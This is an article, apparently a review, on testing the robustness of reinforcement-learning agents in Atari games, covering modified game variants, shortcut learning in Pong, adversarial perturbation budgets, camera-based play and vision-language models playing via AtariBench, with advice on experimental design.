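Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents in 15 games, with three agents per game, for 10 million steps, then tested them on modified versions without further training. The paper's charts of relative change show lower scores under most of the modifications, and in several games the agents failed when the same objects were merely redrawn. The agents trained without sticky actions, so some may have relied partly on fixed routines. That could explain part of the loss when objects move differently, but not when they only look different. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change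 the goal or the best policy, and they recommend reporting the different kinds of modification separately.

### Recoloured objects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used HackAtari to test six learning methods. Most agents had trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames, and the tests used sticky actions. The table shows scores before and after a colour change, averaged over the middle half of the test games. IMPALA is a relative of A3C that gathers experience on many machines at once.

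| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| River Raid: different colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |

These agents receive grey pictures, so a new colour matters only if its brightness differs from the old one's. The usual conversion turns both pure red (255, 0, 0) and a dark green (0, 130, 0) into grey level 76, so swapping them would not change the agent's input. Two recolourings that look equally drastic to a person can therefore affect an agent very differently.

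In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent's attention in Breakout predicts which recolourings harm its performance. They trained ten agents with each of four methods: DQN, QR-DQN (a variant that estimates the whole distribution of returns), A2C and PPO. To measure attention, they distributed credit for the network's output backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel had a share. The attention to an object is the sum of its pixels' shares.

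Agents trained with all four methods first shifted their attention towards the ball and the paddle. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost nothing. As a control, the team recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent.

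The control shows that the effect depends on which object changes, not only on how many pixels change. It doesn't prove that attention to the bricks caused the failures, because the agents that attended more to the bricks also used a different learning method from those that attended less. According to the team, the memory from which DQN and QR-DQN draw their training examples explains part of the difference in attention.

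The two studies disagree about DQN. In Blüml and colleagues' study, DQN scored 144 with red bricks, no worse than its usual 123, although i-DQN, a newer variant, fell from 259 to 103. The networks came from different training runs, and the new bricks may have differed in brightness. PPO coped with the change in both studies, so the evidence that PPO can handle recoloured bricks is stronger than the evidence that DQN cannot.

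### A shortcut in Pong

The computer-controlled opponent in Pong moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent is supposed to follow the ball, but it can also estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Both strategies earn points in the ordinary game, so researchers cannot tell from the score which one the agent has learned. They call the unintended strategy a shortcut.

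Attention maps do not settle the question either, because a PPO agent's maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would if the agent followed the ball and also took the opponent into account.

To separate the two cues, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent "lazy". Their program detects the ball's direction by comparing its position at successive steps. While the ball flies towards the agent, the program keeps writing the opponent's previous height back into memory, so the paddle stands still. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again. This doesn't change the ball's flight towards the agent, so an agent that follows the ball should still return it.

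The PPO agent's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Another PPO agent, trained on the altered game from the start, reached 18.1, so the new version is no harder to learn. Blüml and colleagues later found the same pattern with most other methods:

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 (learns a distribution of returns) | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
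| M-DQN (DQN with a modified reward) | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA lost only three points, so the shortcut is not an inevitable result of training on Pong.

The 2024 experiment also had a small human control group, with as few as three players per game. They averaged −13.7 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 with the lazy opponent. This difference is well within the variation between players, so the change had no measurable effect on their scores. They were much weaker than the agent in ordinary Pong and about equal to it in the altered game. The human result therefore shows that the change is harmless to a player who follows the ball, but it doesn't show that people are better at Pong.

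An agent that does follow the ball could also play worse against a motionless opponent, because the images are unfamiliar. However, two further findings support the shortcut explanation. Agents also fail to catch the ball when the opponent is hidden, and earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues found that symbolic agents, which make decisions from a list of objects, rely on the opponent in the same way.

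### Games that become easier for people

Blüml and colleagues compared agents with people more systematically. For each of 15 games, they chose one change that they expected to make the game easier or leave it about as hard. Their paper gives 128 participants in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight per game. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

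People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and by more in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents' scores fell in most games. Even IMPALA, which held up better overall than the other five methods, lost more than half of its score in 10 games.

The design somewhat favours the human players. They always played the altered game last, after more practice, and could keep learning as they played it, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A control group that kept playing the original game would have shown how much of the players' improvement came from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference between people and agents, because many agents dropped to the level of random play.

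The smaller study from 2024 adds a useful check: it also trained PPO agents on the altered games.

| Change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway: cars at equal speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
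| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In Boxing, people also did worse, so a player cannot ignore that change. In Kangaroo, the change removed the monkeys, which the PPO agents could punch for points. People walked to the joey at the top, whose rescue is the aim of the game, but the agents scored 0 even after training on this safe version. They had earned their points in the original game without learning to reach the joey. Their score therefore shows that they never learned the intended goal, but it does not measure their robustness to a small change.

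In Seaquest without enemies, a DQN's score fell from 5,916 to 268 and a PPO agent's from 1,836 to 0. Some of this loss was unavoidable because shooting enemies is the main source of points in the game.

Freeway with all cars at a standstill is harder to interpret. The DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to 8, whereas IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. An agent that has learned to wait for cars to pass, which is sensible under the old rules, may wait forever in front of one that never moves. In another variant, whose name suggests that the cars stay at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39, more than in the original game. That fits this explanation, though the DQN scored only 6 and IMPALA 11.

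Space Invaders is a cleaner test, because moving the shields slightly hardly changes the best way to play. A three-pixel shift reduced the DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, PPO's from 1,406 to 1,158 and IMPALA's from 11,514 to 8,252. A one-pixel shift still reduced the DQN's score to 1,314, but did not reduce PPO's.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen instead of the full picture. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents. The performance of the most robust ones, SCoBots, which use a decision tree, fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the way a game plays still lowered the scores of object-based agents considerably. A list of objects removes the dependence on colour, but an agent can still learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

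### New mazes and the ALE's own variants

Before these tools existed, researchers could use the games' built-in modes and difficulty levels. In 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN agents trained on one version of a game transferred poorly to another without further training. Blüml and colleagues note that an agent may fail on a harder version because it relied on the wrong cues or simply because that version demands more skill. They chose easier versions to reduce this ambiguity.

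Later work has moved towards custom variants. HackAtari includes the ALE's own modes and difficulty levels alongside its edits, while JAXtari leaves them out and uses its own modifications.

The alternative mazes in Ms. Pac-Man are an intermediate case, because the original programmers designed them as later levels of the game. PPO scored 7,225 in the usual maze but between 326 and 357 in the three alternatives that Blüml and colleagues tested. IMPALA fell from 3,652 to between 631 and 786. In the 2024 study, a PPO agent scored 2,312 in the usual maze and 456 in a new one. After training in the new maze, it scored 2,228 there, so the layout was not much harder to learn.

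A different maze changes which way the agent should turn, so these results measure transfer rather than robustness in the strict sense. They suggest that the agents had learned routes through one maze rather than a general way to navigate. The human participants also scored lower in the new maze, but they lost a smaller share of their score than any of the agents did. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants may also have settled on a safe path that did not work in the new maze, or may have been tired.

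## Reasons to keep testing on Atari games, and objections

Trained agents fail in Atari games when someone recolours an object or stops the opponent, so the games can still expose weaknesses, though a console from 1977 isn't necessarily the best place to look for them. Ordinary scores are now so hard to improve that many researchers consider the ALE saturated. Castro concedes that it may no longer be useful to anyone who only wants programs that play Atari games well, but he defends it as a way to find out how learning methods work. For that purpose, he wants a benchmark that has varied tasks, is familiar to researchers, can be extended, and wasn't designed around a learning method.

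### What the games offer

Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, while researchers who write their own environments may build in faulty rewards or tasks that suit their methods. Castro sees this bias in many recent suites. Modified Atari games reintroduce some of it, because the researcher who makes a change, such as recolouring the cars, also decides which changes to test. The ALE's built-in modes and difficulty levels avoid this problem.

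Failure is also easy to recognise. Anyone watching Pong can see the paddle move away from the ball, whereas a simulated robot's lower score doesn't show whether it fell over or walked slowly.

Atari networks are small enough for researchers to prove that a slightly altered input would not change a particular action. Such proofs get harder as networks get deeper. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) proved that at least 99.69% of their SortRL agents' actions would stay the same under perturbations of up to 1/255 in each of the four usual games (Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner).

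According to Delfosse and colleagues, the ALE is still the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning. Readers who know its games can spot odd results more easily. In Freeway, for example, SortRL scored 27.2 with a perturbation budget of 20/255, and the best earlier method scored 21.2. A reader who knows the game will notice that holding the joystick in one position earns about 21, so the earlier agent may have played little better than one that ignores the screen.

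### Speed and cost

Delfosse and colleagues compared their rewritten games with two fast versions of the emulator. Each program ran many copies of a game at once:

| Software | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| JAXtari (rewritten games) | one A100 graphics card | at least 1,000,000 |
| ALE's vectorised environment | two processors, 128 cores in total | at most 360,000 |
| EnvPool | two processors, 128 cores in total | at most 280,000 |

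On average, JAXtari was about five times as fast as the emulators when it produced images. It was even faster when it only listed the objects on the screen, because it could skip drawing the image.

A PPO agent finished 100 million training steps in under an hour from images, and in under 17 minutes from object lists. At a million steps per second, the game accounts for only 100 seconds of that hour, so most of the time probably goes into running and updating the network. A faster simulator speeds up an attack experiment less than it speeds up ordinary play, because PGD with ten steps needs ten gradient calculations for every decision.

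The emulator is also getting faster. According to Farama, version 0.12.0 of the ALE copies each observation once instead of three times, and the developers expect significant further gains. JAXtari covers only part of the suite, so tests on the remaining games, or on the original modes and difficulty levels, still need the emulator.

### Simple graphics

An Atari screen has flat colours, no shadows and no depth. The emulator draws the same scene with the same pixel values every time, while a camera's pixel values vary between shots of the same scene. Atari results could therefore be misleading about agents that must cope with reflections, blur and changing light.

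In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) had agents play the same games through a camera and a joystick. A small computer runs the ALE and shows the game on a 5-inch display. A camera films the display, and the agent sends its chosen action to a robot whose three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick. The platform costs less than $1,000, and the team's agents learned to play six games on it in about 145 hours of experiments without human intervention.

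The game keeps running while the agent responds. About 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, pass between a picture appearing and the joystick moving, not counting the time the network takes to choose an action. Sticky actions delay a new input by only about six milliseconds on average.

Javed and colleagues also took policies learned on one robot and tested them on another. They report that even small differences between the conditions of learning and use can significantly degrade performance, and they recommend that agents keep learning on the device. This supports the view that fragility isn't limited to emulator images, although switching robots can change how the joystick moves as well as the picture.

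Their agent's preprocessing also removes one kind of visible change. It subtracts the mean of all pixel values from each image and divides by their standard deviation. If brighter lighting turns every value x into αx + β, with α above zero, the mean becomes αm + β and the standard deviation αs. The network then receives

(αx + β − αm − β) / (αs) = (x − m) / s

which is the same as before. Changes in brightness and contrast of this form ruined the standard agents in Korkmaz's experiments. With this normalisation they would have no effect, as long as they last and no pixel reaches the limit of its range. Blurred or shifted pictures would still cause trouble.

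### High scores already reached

Published results usually give a human-normalised score:

100% × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 100% means the agent did as well as one professional games tester, hired by the DQN's developers, did after limited practice. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 10,078% over 57 games for an agent that combines a population of learned policies. The agent trained on a billion frames, five times the common amount.

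The average overstates how far agents have surpassed people, because a few games with enormous scores raise it sharply. An agent with 500,000% in one game and 100% in the other 56 would average 8,870%. Fan and colleagues therefore also counted human world records, and their agent beat 24 of them. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still lists theirs as the best agent. On a scale where random play is 0% and the world record is 100%, their agent averages 77%, and no other agent has passed 80%.

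Agents have more room to improve when they get little practice. Atari 100k, a popular variant of the benchmark, allows under two hours of play in each of 26 games. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) introduces TWISTER, an agent that learns to predict the game. Its mean score was 162% of the human score, a record for agents that learn this way and don't search ahead. Its median was 77%, so it scored below the human tester in at least half of the games. Some agents of other types do better, and Castro counts Atari 100k among the variants where agents have already surpassed the human score.

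A robustness test needs agents that play well, so high scores are not an obstacle. If an agent scores −19 in Pong without an attack, attacking it can't show much about its robustness. But the attack experiments described earlier used DQNs and policy-gradient agents, not population-based agents like the one from Fan and colleagues, so it is still unclear how fragile the best Atari players are.

### The same four games

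Robustness papers since 2020 have repeatedly used Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) lists ten games whose weighted scores approximate the median over all 57 games: Amidar, Battle Zone, Bowling, Double Dunk, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, Name This Game, Phoenix, River Raid and Q*bert. None of the four is on that list. The list predicts ordinary scores rather than robustness, so the four may still be suitable, but nobody has shown that they represent the full suite.

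Which method performs better can depend on the games chosen. Castro compared a DQN with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and found that their ranking changed with the subset of games used.

Tuning can also determine which agent scores higher. Castro recalls that SimPLe's developers reported that their agent, which learns a model of the game, beat Rainbow after a short training period. Another team then tuned Rainbow for the same conditions, and it beat SimPLe by a wide margin. Robustness papers run the same risk when they compare a carefully tuned new defence with an older one at its original settings.

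The remedy is to tune on some games and test on others, as the ALE's creators did, but Castro notes that this practice has become less common. Larger budgets also restore differences that the usual test no longer shows. Nie and colleagues attacked agents in Road Runner with ten steps of PGD:

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
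| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| WocaR | 44,156 | 44,079 | 38,720 | 3,490 |
| RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 |

At 1/255, the four robust agents are practically equal. At 5/255, SortRL scores twelve times as much as SA-DQN.

### An attacker few systems would face

The standard adversary changes the network's input directly, and in most attacks it also knows the network's weights. An intruder with that much access could often change the agent's action instead, so the standard test is a weak forecast of how criminals will attack deployed systems.

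It is more useful as a measurement. A standard agent that loses every point when its input is altered by 1/255 has learned something other than where the ball is, and its ordinary score does not show this.

Visible changes to an agent's input can happen without an attacker, as when the light changes, a camera slips out of place or someone repaints a wall. Tests with such changes therefore matter more than attacks at 1/255 to anyone mainly interested in how deployed systems behave.

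### Procgen and camera-based simulation

Procgen is a suite of simple video games that generates new levels automatically, so an experimenter can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The ALE has no such supply of levels. Nie and colleagues used two of the games, Jumper and CoinRun, with and without PGD at 5/255:

| Game and agent | Training levels, no attack | Training levels, attack | New levels, no attack | New levels, attack |
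|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, standard PPO | 8.69 | 3.42 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| Jumper, SortRL | 9.10 | 9.10 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| CoinRun, standard PPO | 8.31 | 3.32 | 6.65 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun, SortRL | 8.40 | 8.41 | 7.33 | 7.20 |

In Jumper, the attack did not lower SortRL's score, but new levels halved it. An agent can thus be robust to altered pixels without having learned to play levels it hasn't seen, and a test on an unmodified Atari game would measure only the robustness. Procgen is the better choice for testing agents on new layouts. However, researchers wrote it for reinforcement learning, so its games, unlike the ALE's, were not designed independently of the people who test on them.

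Simulated robots with cameras are closer to practical use than Atari games, and the Dreamer agents that control them also fail under worst-case changes to their inputs. But the robots' continuous actions make it harder to prove anything about an agent's score.

### Vision-language models at the joystick

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose vision-language models on 20 games through the ALE. The models are Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 5.1. At each turn, a model receives written instructions, the current picture and short clips of its recent play, and replies with brief reasoning and one to ten actions. The game pauses until the model replies.

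Each model played ten 30-second runs per game, taking ten actions per second. Fu and colleagues base these figures on 30 frames per second, with each action repeated for three frames. The console runs at 60 frames per second, and at that speed a model would take 20 actions per second and a run would last 15 seconds.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the models, and random play ranked near the bottom. Fu and colleagues also tested publicly available agents, each trained on a single game with a form of PPO. These agents were available for 16 of the 20 games and came first in 14 of them. The study has no human scores. Sticky actions were off, which would favour any trained agent that had partly memorised a routine.

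Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 300 turns by three of the players and found errors in 106:

| Kind of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Motion of objects or their future path | 41 |
| Choice or execution of an action | 27 |
| Position of objects relative to each other | 19 |
| Overlooked or misidentified objects | 15 |
| Exploration or rules | 4 |

In Breakout, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, and steered the wrong way. Some errors came from old information. When Fu and colleagues repeated 28 turns that had contained wrong statements about positions, 11 of the new answers contained such an error. When they removed the history and left only the current picture, 3 did.

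AtariBench tests competence, not robustness to altered inputs, because it leaves the images, object colours and rules unchanged. A low score shows that a model plays badly, but not how much worse it would play on a modified screen. The results may also become outdated quickly. On 60 multiple-choice questions about game scenes, the judge answered 93% correctly, compared with 86% for the best of the tested players.

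The same set-up could test robustness if the models played modified games. Delfosse and colleagues suggest this for JAXtari, to find out whether a model's general knowledge helps when a game changes. But repeated tests would be expensive. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 200 runs cost an estimated $522, and testing it on each further modified version of all 20 games would cost about as much again.

### Designing an informative test

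The experimenter should choose the games before seeing any results and tune on different ones. Road Runner and Bank Heist allow comparison with earlier work, and Q*bert, River Raid, Amidar and Phoenix would extend the test beyond the usual four games. Pong is most useful as a check on the attack. If PGD at 1/255 doesn't bring a standard DQN's score close to −21, the attack probably contains an error.

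Every game also needs random play and the best fixed joystick position as baselines, since neither uses the screen. If an agent doesn't clearly beat both on unaltered images, the game is a poor test of how it handles altered ones. AtariBench has a useful check, which counts the gap between the best model and random play as large enough if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations of the scores.

Both training and testing should use sticky actions with ς = 0.25. The report should state this value along with the ALE version, frame skip and action set, and whether the adversary may alter the whole stack of frames.

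Testing at a single perturbation budget reveals little about an agent's robustness. Standard agents need budgets well below 1/255, such as 0.0002 and 0.0005, because nearly all DQNs fail completely at 1/255. For robustly trained agents, 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255 are good starting points, and experimenters should then raise the budget until the score falls. Results for visible changes that preserve the best action, such as a shifted picture or recoloured cars, should be reported separately because no pixel budget represents them.

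A high score under ten steps of PGD is not enough evidence of robustness. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a standard A3C agent still scored 21 in Pong under this attack with a perturbation budget of 3/255. Sun and colleagues' learned attack had reduced a standard A2C agent, a close relative, to −13 with a budget of 0.0005, less than a twentieth as large. The two agents came from different training runs, but the PGD result is no reason to call A3C robust.

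Nie and colleagues used 30 steps and attacks with several random starting points for their largest budgets. An experimenter should keep adding steps and starting points until the score stops falling, then try a learned attack that plans over the whole game, and report the lowest score. Comparing these attacks with random noise of the same size shows how much of the damage depends on the direction of the change.

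The number of trained agents matters more than the number of games each one plays. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Bank Heist scores averaged over ten training runs: 809 points for its own agent, MR.Q (95% confidence interval 639 to 960), and 187 for PPO (41 to 421). A difference of a few points between two robust agents in this game is not evidence that one is better if each was trained only once.

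With n trained agents that play m games each, the standard error of the average score is

√( σ_A²/n + σ_G²/(nm) )

where σ_A is the spread between agents and σ_G the spread between games by the same agent. MR.Q's interval implies a σ_A of about 260. Suppose σ_G is 100. One agent that plays 50 games then gives a standard error of 260, while ten agents that play five games each give 83, although the total number of games is the same. Measuring each agent with and without the perturbation and averaging the differences usually reduces the error further, because much of the variation between agents cancels.

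Ten agents per method and game are a good target, and five are a reasonable minimum for a first comparison. With robust training, even five agents take a long time to train. Zhang and colleagues needed about 50 hours to train each agent using SA-DQN with bounds, so five agents in each of six games would take about 1,500 hours on a graphics card like theirs.
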